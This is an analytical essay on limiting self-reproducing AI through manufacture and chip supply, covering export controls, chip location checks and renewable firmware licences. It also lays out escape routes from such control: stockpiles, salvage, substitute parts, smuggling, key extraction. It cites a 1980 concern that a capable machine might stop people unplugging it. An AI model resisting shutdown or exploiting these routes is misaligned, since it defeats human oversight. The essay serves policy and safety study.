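# Controlling Autonomous, Self-Reproducing AI Through Manufacture and Deployment Decisions

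## What control through manufacture means, and what self-reproduction changes

Manufacture control means limiting a kind of machine by deciding whether anyone makes it, who makes it, and from what parts. Much of the control people have over machines today comes from these decisions and from decisions about deploying and repairing machines. A transport ministry can refuse to approve a car model, an airline can leave an aircraft in its hangar, and a tractor maker can stop selling spare parts. Such decisions affect how many machines there are and where they run, without changing anything inside them.

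Control through manufacture depends on the fact that machines do not reproduce themselves. Artificial intelligence (AI) could change that. Software can copy itself from one computer to another, and AI might one day run the mines and factories that supply the parts for more mines and factories. How much control would remain in either case depends partly on engineering and partly on simple arithmetic about how fast the systems reproduce and how fast they are lost. The arithmetic shows that control can depend heavily on a single part that the machines cannot make.

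### The proposal at its strongest

The argument for relying on manufacture and deployment decisions is that machines depend on people to build them, switch them on, pay for their power and repair them. So if a kind of machine turns out badly, people can stop building it, and the existing ones will eventually wear out.

Control through manufacture is attractive because people don't have to understand how the machine works inside, teach it good aims, or get it to obey. They don't have to win a contest with it either, because they exercise this control mostly by not building or running machines. An AI system with thoroughly bad aims would still need somebody to build its computer and pay for its electricity. People can also drop one design and continue another, as dog breeders do, so that over the years the surviving designs are the ones that suited their buyers.

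The idea of control through manufacture treats "people" as a single decision-maker, which is doubtful for any profitable machine. Rival firms, states and millions of owners each decide for themselves, so a machine can survive even if only some of them want it. This problem already exists with ordinary machines. Self-reproduction would add a new one, because new machines could be made without any human decision.

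### Terms

Manufacture control applies before a machine exists. *Deployment control* means limiting a machine or an AI model by deciding whether, where and under what conditions it may be used. *Maintenance control* means limiting a machine already in use by supplying or withholding repairs, parts, updates or remote services. For example, a government exercises manufacture control over delivery drones by blocking the sale of their motors, a city exercises deployment control by forbidding flights over its centre, and a maker exercises maintenance control by refusing to sell replacement batteries.

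*Autonomy* is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out the steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. It is distinct from the ability to reproduce. For example, a driverless taxi has considerable autonomy but does not reproduce, while a computer worm makes many copies of itself without planning.

*Self-reproduction* means that a system makes a working copy of itself that can do the same. The two forms are *software copying*, in which a program places a working copy of itself on an existing computer, and *physical reproduction*, in which a system builds new hardware. The evidence about the two differs so sharply that a claim about "self-replicating AI" means little unless it specifies the form.

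The main question for physical reproduction is *closure*, the share of its parts, energy and instructions that a system can supply itself. An *outside part* is a component that the system needs but cannot make. According to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, an engineering analysis of lunar self-replication, full closure requires the factory to make all of its components and every tool used to make them.

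Self-reproducing machines can depend heavily on parts made elsewhere. Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, has run a plant since 1998 in which a two-armed robot assembles smaller robots, using a vision sensor and six force sensors to correct position errors. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, counts the robots in this factory as effectively self-replicating, "given parts." That qualification matters because the robots would stop multiplying if Fanuc's suppliers stopped delivering.

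A whole industrial economy is at the other extreme. The factories of the United States, taken together, can make more factories, and Freitas and Merkle treat this as proof that full closure of materials and energy is possible. They call such an economy "self-replicating" whether people or computers control it. That usage is reasonable for engineers, but it obscures what matters for control, because human workers are currently among the economy's components and can stop working. Such an economy escapes control through manufacture only when machines can do the work that people now do.

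### Butler's breeding machines

The worry predates computers. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler sent a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines", which he signed "Cellarius". The letter, collected in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces*, applies Charles Darwin's new theory to clocks and steam engines. Butler suggested that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals, and he expected this process to produce a successor to the human race.

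Much of Butler's letter is playful, but it explains fairly exactly why people still controlled machines. Machines needed people to fuel them, repair them and build new ones. Until machines developed reproductive organs, Butler wrote, they were "entirely dependent upon man for even the continuance of their species." He thought people might well choose to develop such organs, since they had every interest in doing so, and machinery was already being used to make machinery.

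Butler then called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if anyone thought this impossible, the impossibility proved that servitude had begun. This point is separate from the one about breeding. A society may be physically able to stop making machines but unable to bear the consequences, whether or not the machines can reproduce.

Butler's own later writing is a reason not to read him as a prophet. In 1865 he published a reply to himself in the same newspaper, arguing that machines are better seen as extra limbs of the human body than as creatures with their own future. After working the theme into his novel *Erewhon*, he told Darwin in a letter of 11 May 1872 that the chapter on machines only showed how a little ingenuity can defend an absurd proposition. The two articles are still a good guide to the disagreement about control, because whoever controls the body controls machines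 that are its limbs, while control of machines that are a breeding population depends on who governs the breeding.

### Von Neumann's constructor

Butler had no idea how a machine could reproduce. The mathematician John von Neumann supplied the logic in a 1948 lecture. Von Neumann (1951), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, imagined a machine in a reservoir in which elementary parts float in large numbers. About a dozen kinds of part would do. The machine has three working units and a set of instructions:

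- A, a builder, which reads a description of any machine and assembles that machine from the floating parts.
- B, a copier, which duplicates any description.
- C, a control unit, which runs A and B in the right order.
- I, a description, which is itself an object made of the same elementary parts.

The three units together form a machine, D, which carries a description of D. The control unit has the builder read the description and assemble a new D, with an empty slot for instructions. It then has the copier duplicate the description, puts the duplicate into the slot, and releases the new machine. The new machine has everything the original had, so it can repeat the process.

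Von Neumann's machine uses its description in two ways. The builder interprets it as orders, and the copier then duplicates it mark by mark without interpreting it. The description covers only D and leaves itself out, which answers a long-standing objection to self-reproducing machines. People had argued that such a machine would need a complete description of itself, and that because the description is part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Living cells do something similar with DNA, which they both read to make proteins and copy for the next generation.

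According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann wanted to find the least complexity at which machines could evolve. He regarded bare self-replication as trivial, since crystals manage it. Below some threshold of complexity, he argued, a machine can make only machines simpler than itself, but above it, a machine can make its equal or better. His scheme allows for this because the description may cover an additional device F alongside D. If the F portion changes, the offspring can still reproduce, but they carry a different device and pass the change on. The maker of the original machine therefore decides what that machine is like, but its descendants need not keep to that decision, because their description can change.

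Von Neumann's proof settled the question of instructions but assumed away supply and repair, and manufacture control depends on most of what it left out. The reservoir simply provides finished parts. The history *From Idea to Reality* points out that the design also made no provision for fuel or energy and had no way to maintain itself against damage.

A program on a computer is in nearly the same position as the machine in the reservoir, because the processor, memory and electricity are already there and only the instructions have to be copied. This explains why software copying came so early. *From Idea to Reality* dates the first experiments with self-reproducing patterns inside a computer to 1953, when they ran in the memory of a single machine at Princeton. A robot has no such ready supply of parts unless people provide it.

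### NASA's lunar factory

The first serious attempt to account for the reservoir came in the summer of 1980, when NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education sponsored a ten-week study at the University of Santa Clara. One of its teams asked what it would take to build a factory on the Moon that could make more factories. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, reports the results.

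The team imagined landing a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon. Robots would unpack it, pave a platform with melted lunar soil, put up a canopy of solar cells supplying about 1.7 megawatts, and start mining, refining, fabricating and assembling. After a year of setting up, the factory would produce its own mass in machinery each working year. If every new unit then built a copy of itself, there would be N = 2^(T−1) units after T working years, or 512 after ten, which the team counted as twenty calendar years. If the units instead worked together on one copy at a time, each copy would enter service sooner, and there would be 12,367 units after the same period.

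The growth figures assume that the factory can copy itself at all. The team's work on closure is more useful. The team distinguished matter, energy and information closure, and for each it asked whether the factory could make everything it needs, make enough of it, and make it fast enough. Every gap requires another machine, which has parts of its own and may open new gaps. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, q further kinds. The total is then 1,000 × (1 + q + q² + ...), which comes to 2,000 if q is 0.5 and 10,000 if q is 0.9. If q is 1 or more, the list never ends and closure is impossible. A working industrial economy shows that the list can end. Freitas and Gilbreath say that nobody on the team knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

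The 90–96% closure often cited as NASA's finding for a lunar factory comes from earlier studies of space manufacturing, and it applied to particular production processes that did not reproduce themselves. The NASA team itself calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory must process to obtain each chemical element in a kilogram of new factory. For a given element, this is the element's share of the machine, divided by its share of the soil and by the efficiency of extraction, which the team took to be 0.93.

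The rare elements in a machine determine how much lunar soil is needed to build it. Iron makes up 13.2% of the soil in the lunar plains, so a machine that was half iron would need only about 4 kg of soil per kilogram of machine to supply the iron. Carbon makes up about 104 parts per million, so a machine that was just 1% carbon would need about 100 kg of soil per kilogram of machine to supply the carbon.

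The team ran the calculation for three possible compositions. For complete closure, a factory with the 84 elements of American industry would need 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram, one with 28 elements would need 1,631 kg, and the team's frugal 18-element design would need 45 kg. Yet all three passed 90% closure at between 2 and 14 kg. The last few percent required ten to a thousand times as much raw material as everything before. The team concluded that it might well be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and ship the remainder from Earth as "vitamin parts", the field's name for parts supplied from outside, by analogy with the vitamins a body needs but cannot make.

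This is good evidence that near-complete closure of *materials* is much easier than complete closure. It is weaker evidence about finished components, since a factory can have plenty of silicon and still be unable to make a processor. It also comes from a summer's work on paper, and nobody built the factory. In a later plan, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) propose landing as little as 12 tons of equipment over about 20 years, starting with a system that cannot reproduce rather than a complete seed, and raising its closure step by step. Under such a plan, the need for outside parts would shrink gradually, and the people shipping them may not notice when the system can do without them.

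The 1980 team also saw two problems with the idea that "we can always pull out the plug." The first, which Butler had raised, was that people come to depend on a technology. The team asked whether anyone could really unplug all the computers in use in 1980. The second was that a sufficiently capable machine might learn to stop people from unplugging it. The team judged that a machine could do this only if it could form new concepts, inspect itself, write its own programs and rebuild or rewire its own parts. It did not settle whether these abilities would be enough.

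The team expected large factories to be fairly easy to stop, because each draws its power from a central plant that a remote signal could cut off. It worried more about small reproducing machines, of roughly 100 kg to 10 tons, because people might find it almost physically impossible to keep control once a large population of them existed.

### A model of the stock

How much a production ban achieves depends on a balance between additions and removals, and a very small model captures it. Let N be the stock of machines in use. People make m machines a year. Each existing machine makes b more a year. A share d of the stock goes out of use each year because machines wear out, because somebody switches them off, or because somebody destroys them; d is the *removal rate*. Then

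yearly change in N = m + (b − d)N

with additions and removals going on continuously through the year. The model is a simple illustration and not a forecast. It treats all machines as alike, keeps b and d constant, and leaves out any reaction by people or by the machines. The values below make the arithmetic easy. They are not measurements, though one of them, b = 0.9, sits close to the NASA team's assumption of one copy per unit per working year.

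Manufacture control acts on m. Maintenance control raises d, since unrepaired machines fail sooner. Deployment control can act on m by keeping new machines out of service, or raise d by taking old ones out.

Ordinary machines have b = 0. With d = 0.2, their average working life is five years. If people make 100,000 a year, the stock settles at m/d = 500,000, where additions equal removals. A production ban sets m = 0. The stock then shrinks at a continuous rate of 20% a year and halves in about 3.5 years (3.1 if removals are calculated once a year). A tenth of the machines would still be running after eleven and a half years. So even in the most favourable case a production ban works slowly, and reducing the stock faster requires raising d as well.

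Let the machines reproduce and the same ban has quite different effects.

| Copies per machine per year (b) | Stock after a complete ban on human production, with d = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | Halves in about 3.5 years |
| 0.1 | Halves in about 7 years |
| 0.2 | Stays level |
| 0.3 | Doubles in about 7 years |
| 0.9 | Doubles in about 1 year |

If b is less than d, a ban on manufacture still works, though self-reproduction makes it slower. If b exceeds d, the population grows despite the ban, because the ban removes only m, which soon becomes a negligible part of the total. To shrink a population with b = 0.9, people would have to push the removal rate above 0.9, which means cutting the average working life from five years to about thirteen months. They would have to find and remove existing machines, not just stop building new ones.

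Self-reproduction also changes which designs spread, from those that buyers want to those that copy themselves quickly. Freitas and Gilbreath describe the simplest case, in which a machine that neglects its assigned work to concentrate on reproducing could soon have more descendants than the machines that do their jobs.

### The outside part

The table assumes that the machines can build complete copies. Suppose instead that each needs one set of outside parts, and that people supply V sets a year. However large b may be, no more than V new machines can appear in a year. Removals go on at dN, so the stock rises only until dN equals V. The ceiling is

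N = V/d

With V = 100,000 and d = 0.2, the ceiling is 500,000 machines, the same number that people would sustain by making 100,000 complete machines a year. Dependence on the outside part therefore fully restores control through manufacture, and whoever makes the part holds that control.

Early growth gives no sign of the ceiling. If the stock starts at 1,000 machines and b = 0.9, it doubles yearly for almost seven years, because the machines need fewer sets than the supplier offers. At about 111,000 machines, sets run short and growth slows, and the stock takes another ten years to reach 450,000. If the supplier cut V to zero in the sixth year, the stock would stop doubling and start to halve every 3.5 years. An observer who had seen only the exponential growth before the cut might wrongly conclude that nothing could stop it.

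This also shows why a closure percentage can mislead as a measure of independence. A factory that makes 96% of its own mass needs only a twenty-fifth of the cargo from Earth, but without the remaining 4% it makes no copies, and b is zero. If a machine needs several outside parts, the scarcest one limits how many copies it can make, and the others hardly matter.

Designers can deliberately make a machine depend on an outside part. In one family of designs, which Freitas and Merkle call the broadcast architecture, the instructions are kept outside the machine and broadcast to it. The NASA team considered selling an infertile "mule" factory that could manufacture rapidly but lacked some element necessary for copying itself. The team immediately foresaw a weakness in this plan, a black market in kits to restore fertility. In the model, V counts every set that arrives, whether or not anyone licensed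 it.

### What weakens the ceiling

Stockpiles weaken this control for a while. Suppose the population of machines is at its ceiling of 500,000 when the supplier stops deliveries, and another 500,000 sets are in storage. If the machines use these sets only to replace losses, the population stays level for five years before it starts to fall. If they build as fast as they can, it climbs to nearly 890,000 in about ten months, then declines once the sets run out. A stockpile cannot sustain the population permanently, but it can give the machines several years to work on the other two escapes.

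Salvage does more lasting damage. Say a fraction r of the sets in dead machines is fit for use again. Each year dN machines die and yield rdN sets, so new construction can reach V + rdN. Setting that equal to removals gives a new ceiling:

N = V/(d(1 − r))

If half the sets survive their machines, the ceiling doubles to a million, and if nine in ten do, it rises to five million. Salvage also makes cutting off the supply less effective, because the stock then shrinks at d(1 − r) instead of d. It halves in about 7 years with r = 0.5 and in about 35 with r = 0.9. A durable outside part therefore gives much less control than one that wears out with the machine, and crushing removed machines is more effective than leaving them in a yard, where their sets can be salvaged.

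The same formula also applies to software copying. The outside part is a computer with spare capacity, and deleting a copy of a program leaves the computer intact for the next copy, so the salvage fraction is close to 1. Stopping the production of new computers would limit further growth, but it would reduce the number of running copies only as fast as the existing computers broke down. A program that copied itself once a day would have a b of 365. Controlling software quickly therefore requires acting on the computers already in use.

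Substitutes are the most serious threat because a replacement that the machines can make themselves removes the ceiling altogether, whereas a redesign that halves the number of outside parts per machine only doubles it. Even a crude replacement can be enough. Suppose machines that use one take three times as long to build a copy, so that b falls from 0.9 to 0.3. That is still above a removal rate of 0.2, so the stock keeps growing, though it doubles every seven years instead of every year, and suppliers cannot stop this growth by withholding parts.

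So an outside part gives control for as long as it is too hard for the system to make the part or work without it. Freitas and Merkle report that the engineers expected microelectronics to remain an outside part the longest. It topped everyone's list of vitamin parts because producing a few ounces of microchips takes many tons of equipment.

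## Computer chips as the part that AI cannot yet make for itself

Advanced chips are still the best candidate for a part that AI needs and people could withhold. An AI system runs on them, and any robots it might one day use to build hardware would need them too. AI already helps engineers design chips, but people still build, supply and run the factories.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three ways AI could speed up its own development. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or use robots to build more chips. Forethought expects AI to take over chip production last, because the work runs from mining to factory construction and needs robotics, which has advanced slowly. Building a new chip factory also takes years, while training a new model takes about three months. Better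 software and chip designs get more out of each factory, but AI would still depend on people to run the factories.

### The supply chain

Lithography is the tightest bottleneck in the chip supply chain. A lithography machine uses light to print a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. To produce it, the machine fires a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it ships a few dozen a year. An American research programme began work on the method in 1997, and the first chips made this way went on sale in 2019. A rival starting now would have the advantage of knowing that the method works. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government wanted chips from it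 by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The next step is fabrication, in which a chip factory, or fab, puts each wafer through many hundreds of steps over several months. TSMC of Taiwan earned about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025 and made roughly nine in ten of the most advanced processors. Samsung and Intel are the only other firms close to it. Even TSMC, which already knew how to build and run such fabs, took four and a half years after announcing its first advanced fab in Arizona to reach volume production there.

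An AI processor also needs very fast memory beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix had more than half of the market in 2025. Packaging then joins the processor and the memory on a single base. TSMC does most of this work too, and a shortage of packaging capacity limited the supply of AI chips in 2023 and 2024. Adding packaging lines takes a year or two, much less time than building a fab.

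Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips but manufactures none of them. It is easier to compete with than TSMC or ASML, because Google, Amazon and AMD design competing processors and a well-funded team can develop one in two or three years. Most of these competitors depend on TSMC to make their chips.

Data centres are the least concentrated step. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took a little over 60% of the world's spending on cloud computing in 2025, but many other companies and governments own data centres too. They are also quick to build. Elon Musk's company xAI had its first 100,000-chip site in Memphis running in 122 days. Anyone trying to withhold computing power at this step would need many owners to cooperate, whereas at the lithography step one company's cooperation would be enough.

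Despite the concentration at ASML, a machine would have to replace more than one company. ASML buys from thousands of suppliers, and its machines are useless without the specialists who install and service them. Each part that a factory makes for itself requires further parts, a problem the NASA team met on paper in 1980.

### How export licences work

The closest real test of withholding chips is the United States' attempt, since 2022, to keep the best ones from China. The test is imperfect because China is a state with its own engineers and a great deal of money, and nobody has yet tried to withhold chips from an AI system. But an AI system seeking chips would probably have to get them the same way a restricted company does, by buying through intermediaries, renting, or finding another supplier.

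The policy began on 7 October 2022. The first rules blocked designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. An exporter must work out whether a chip's performance puts it on the controlled list, and then whether the destination, the buyer or the intended use triggers a licence requirement. If so, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, which can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so TSMC cannot avoid them by manufacturing in Taiwan.

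Export conditions on chips can be detailed. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) lets some chips go to China only if total shipments of the product to China and Macau are no more than half of what its maker ships to users in the United States. An outside laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves the country, and applicants must list any remote users in China and seven other places.

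Companies quickly found ways around the early export controls. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for its Chinese customers, and BIS judged that these offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, according to a policy report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). BIS extended the controls to many more chips in October 2023. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* identifies two further mistakes in the rules. BIS underestimated how much a developer could do by using many weaker chips together. It also relied heavily on a limit on the speed of connections between chips, which a manufacturer could evade by understating the speed or by selling chips whose speed the buyer could adjust later.

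### Renting instead of buying

A company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent access to one. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company, used cloud services to access Nvidia's A100 chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* points out that U.S. export controls restricted chip sales but did not clearly cover renting out the same computing power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers.

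BIS closed part of this gap with its ownership rules. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that in May 2026 BIS confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, wherever those subsidiaries are. The gap remained for data centres that had Chinese customers but belonged to other companies.

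A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 regulates the renting of advanced chips by attaching a condition to their export or later transfer. Its purpose, according to BIS (2026), is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that an exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

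"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The rule counts data centres together if they share work as a single system. It also covers a data centre that starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Existing providers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

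Morrison Foerster report that the rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. The rule also rescinds most of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, including the category under which BIS would have controlled exports of some model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Chips that stay in the United States present a different legal problem because they are never exported. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of these chips over the internet. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. IAPS argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

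The best early evidence of the November rule's effect comes from two Chinese developers. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Its rival Z.AI had hoped to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters by the end of the year, but the new restrictions could delay it until 2027.

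These forecasts come from unnamed people in the first week of the rule, and the rule is not the only cause of delay. OpenAI and Anthropic had also become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation could weaken the chip controls, since it lets Chinese developers draw on the capabilities of American models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both pressures as increasing together, so it is hard to tell how much of a delay comes from chips. If Moonshot's forecast is right, it would still release models at half its current rate even if it lost all its overseas computing.

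### Smuggling and the bills in Congress

Smuggled chips are the present-day counterpart of the black-market fertility kits that worried the NASA team. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The width of that range suggests that the authorities know little about where chips go after the first sale. The existence of the trade is no longer in dispute. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged it at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026.

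On the same day the last lawmaker whose approval was necessary agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal describes what each would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Blackwell, the generation after Nvidia's H200, for at least 18 months. It also targets remote access, and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
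- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own rules into line. Companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reported on 9 December that the defence bill takes language from all three. The MATCH Act applies where there are the fewest machines to control. Checking a few dozen large EUV machines is much easier than checking millions of chips small enough to carry in a suitcase.

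### Chips that report where they are

A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far a chip can be from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. Someone trying to cheat can add delay to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. Checks from several servers in different places narrow down where the chip is.

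Nvidia has built software, called Fleet Intelligence, that checks where its AI chips are. On 30 November 2026 it said that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the system combines signal delay with server data and covers more than 100,000 chips. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date, and that a Georgetown University research centre says such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

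A location check accurate to within twenty miles can distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not always from a data centre across the Malaysian border. An owner can also disconnect a chip from the internet, after which the check shows only that the chip has stopped responding. A thief who extracts the secret key could answer the check from another machine located where the chip is supposed to be. Even if the location is correct, Nvidia can't tell from it who is using the chip. The check makes smuggling harder to hide, but somebody still has to find the missing chips.

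### Chips that need a renewable licence

A stronger proposal would make chips stop working unless somebody keeps approving them. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (2024) describes a simple version. The firmware, the chip's built-in software, lets the chip run only while it has a valid licence. To renew the licence, the owner sends the regulator a code from the chip and gets back a new licence signed with the regulator's secret key. The chip checks the signature itself, so it doesn't need to be online.

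In the earlier model, expiring licences turn chips from a durable outside part into one that runs out, so salvage no longer helps. If licences lasted 90 days, a regulator could halt every licensed chip within 90 days by stopping all renewals, however many copies of an AI were running and however many spare chips the owners had stored.

Most of the components exist. Petrie found that Nvidia's H100 appeared to have the necessary security features, and Intel has sold server processors with functions that customers unlock by buying a licence. But no one has deployed such a system to control AI chips, and Nvidia opposes the idea. Its security chief, David Reber, argued in 2025 that hackers and hostile states could exploit an off switch in a chip.

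Restrictions on chips have been bypassed before. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics chips that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining, because miners were buying up cards meant for video games. Within weeks Nvidia released a test driver that accidentally removed the limit on one model, and by the following year miners had software that removed it on others. A licence system for AI chips would have better security, but also much richer opponents. Petrie concedes that physical attacks could defeat the firmware version, though he thinks they would be expensive to repeat on thousands of chips. Theft of the regulator's signing key would be worse, since the thief could license any chip.

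Firmware could in principle bring existing chips into the scheme, but only if their owners install it, and the owners the scheme is meant to control have the most reason to refuse.

### Old chips and better algorithms

Without licences, a ban on new chips leaves the existing ones running, possibly for a long time. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips in 2024, it counted about 220 interruptions from faults in the chips or their memory in 54 days, a yearly rate of about 9% of the chips. Even if every such fault had destroyed a chip, which overstates the losses, it would have taken nearly eight years to lose half of them.

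Each chip becomes more useful as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 1,000 chips today would need about 167 in a year and 28 in two. To keep the remaining chips from training more capable AI than the full stock can today, people would have to remove about five-sixths of the chips in use every year.

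By the same arithmetic, any fixed threshold becomes less effective over time, including the one in the November rule. Suppose a company rents 750 H100s, just within the limit, and runs them at 40% of their top speed. The table shows how long it would need to train a model that matches one requiring 10^26 operations to train today.

| Years of algorithmic progress | Chips needed for a run that takes 1,000 today | Time for 750 H100s to match a 10^26-operation model |
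|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | About 10.7 years |
| 1 | 167 | About 21 months |
| 2 | 28 | About 3.5 months |

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Its fixed threshold had the same weakness as the export limit, because better algorithms let increasingly capable models fall below it.

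Z.AI is a small example of this. While its 3-trillion-parameter model was running late, it released GLM-5.4, built on a 750-billion-parameter model. The Business Times reports Z.AI's claim that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times its size.

However, a serious chip shortage would slow the sixfold gain as well, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. The figures in the table would then come later. How much later is the main uncertainty, because the estimate comes from years when the chip supply was growing fast. Forethought gives about even odds that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress, and guesses that software efficiency could rise about a trillionfold before reaching physical limits. It would therefore be unwise to count on algorithms reaching their limits first.

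Chips also limit how many copies of a model can work at once, because each copy needs computing power for as long as it runs. AI agents doing the work of a million people would need a great many chips, even if training them took few. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to run models as well as to train them, and small models already run on household devices, which controls on data-centre chips do not cover. Chip controls therefore seem better at limiting how much work advanced AI does than at preventing it from existing.

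### Buying time, or building a rival

Supporters of chip controls argue that even a temporary delay is worth having. Moonshot's expected slowdown is an example, but EUV machines are stronger evidence for their case. China had no production EUV machine at the end of 2025, more than six years after chips made with such machines went on sale. People could use a delay that long to improve safety methods or negotiate a treaty.

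The opposing argument is that controls encourage the growth of Chinese suppliers that eventually make the controls ineffective. A Chinese company has little reason to buy worse chips from Huawei unless a ban stops it from buying the best ones from Nvidia. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese firm SMIC. According to CSIS, this was well beyond the level at which the controls were supposed to hold SMIC. Another policy report, republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), found that toolmakers in third countries had also used America's unilateral controls to win business from Chinese customers. American and allied companies, meanwhile, lose money that they could spend on research. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, according to Faisal.

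The harm the controls do in this way depends on what China would have done without them. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first big American controls, so it already wanted independence. The controls probably did more to guarantee customers for Chinese chips than to create that ambition. They have also worked much better on lithography machines, which have one seller, than on finished chips, which have many resellers. This favours controlling equipment, with allied governments taking part, over trying to control chips after they are sold.

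With a Chinese supply chain, AI would still depend on people, since people would run that one too, but a cutoff would work only if both the US and Chinese governments wanted it. The rivalry may also lead each side to build more chips, which would still be running if the two governments later agreed to a cutoff.

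## How far machines are from building and repairing themselves

Besides supplying chips, people dig up ore, carry parts to assembly lines, free jammed machines and climb poles to mend cables. Even an AI with all the chips it needed would soon stop running if nobody did this work. How much control people keep through manufacture therefore depends on how much of the work robots can take over.

### Robots in use today

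Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as seven years before. The figure comes from *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association. Most of these robots are arms that stay in one spot and repeat a programmed movement, such as welding a seam or loading a press.

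Factories worldwide installed about 600,000 industrial robots that year. China installed 354,000, the United States 38,500, Japan 36,200, South Korea 30,000 and Germany just under 25,000. Electronics, car and metalworking plants took about seven in ten of China's robots, and Chinese makers supplied 55% of them, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) expects factories to install 806,000 robots in 2029.

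Factory workers still far outnumber industrial robots. In 2023, factories worldwide had 162 robots for every 10,000 employees. Even South Korea, the most automated country by this measure, had about ten workers per robot.

Existing robots would also keep working for years after a production ban. Factories have installed more than 500,000 a year since 2021, so over half of the 5 million are at most five years old. If robots last twelve years, as the IFR has usually assumed, more than half of today's would still be running seven years after production stopped, as long as people kept repairing them.

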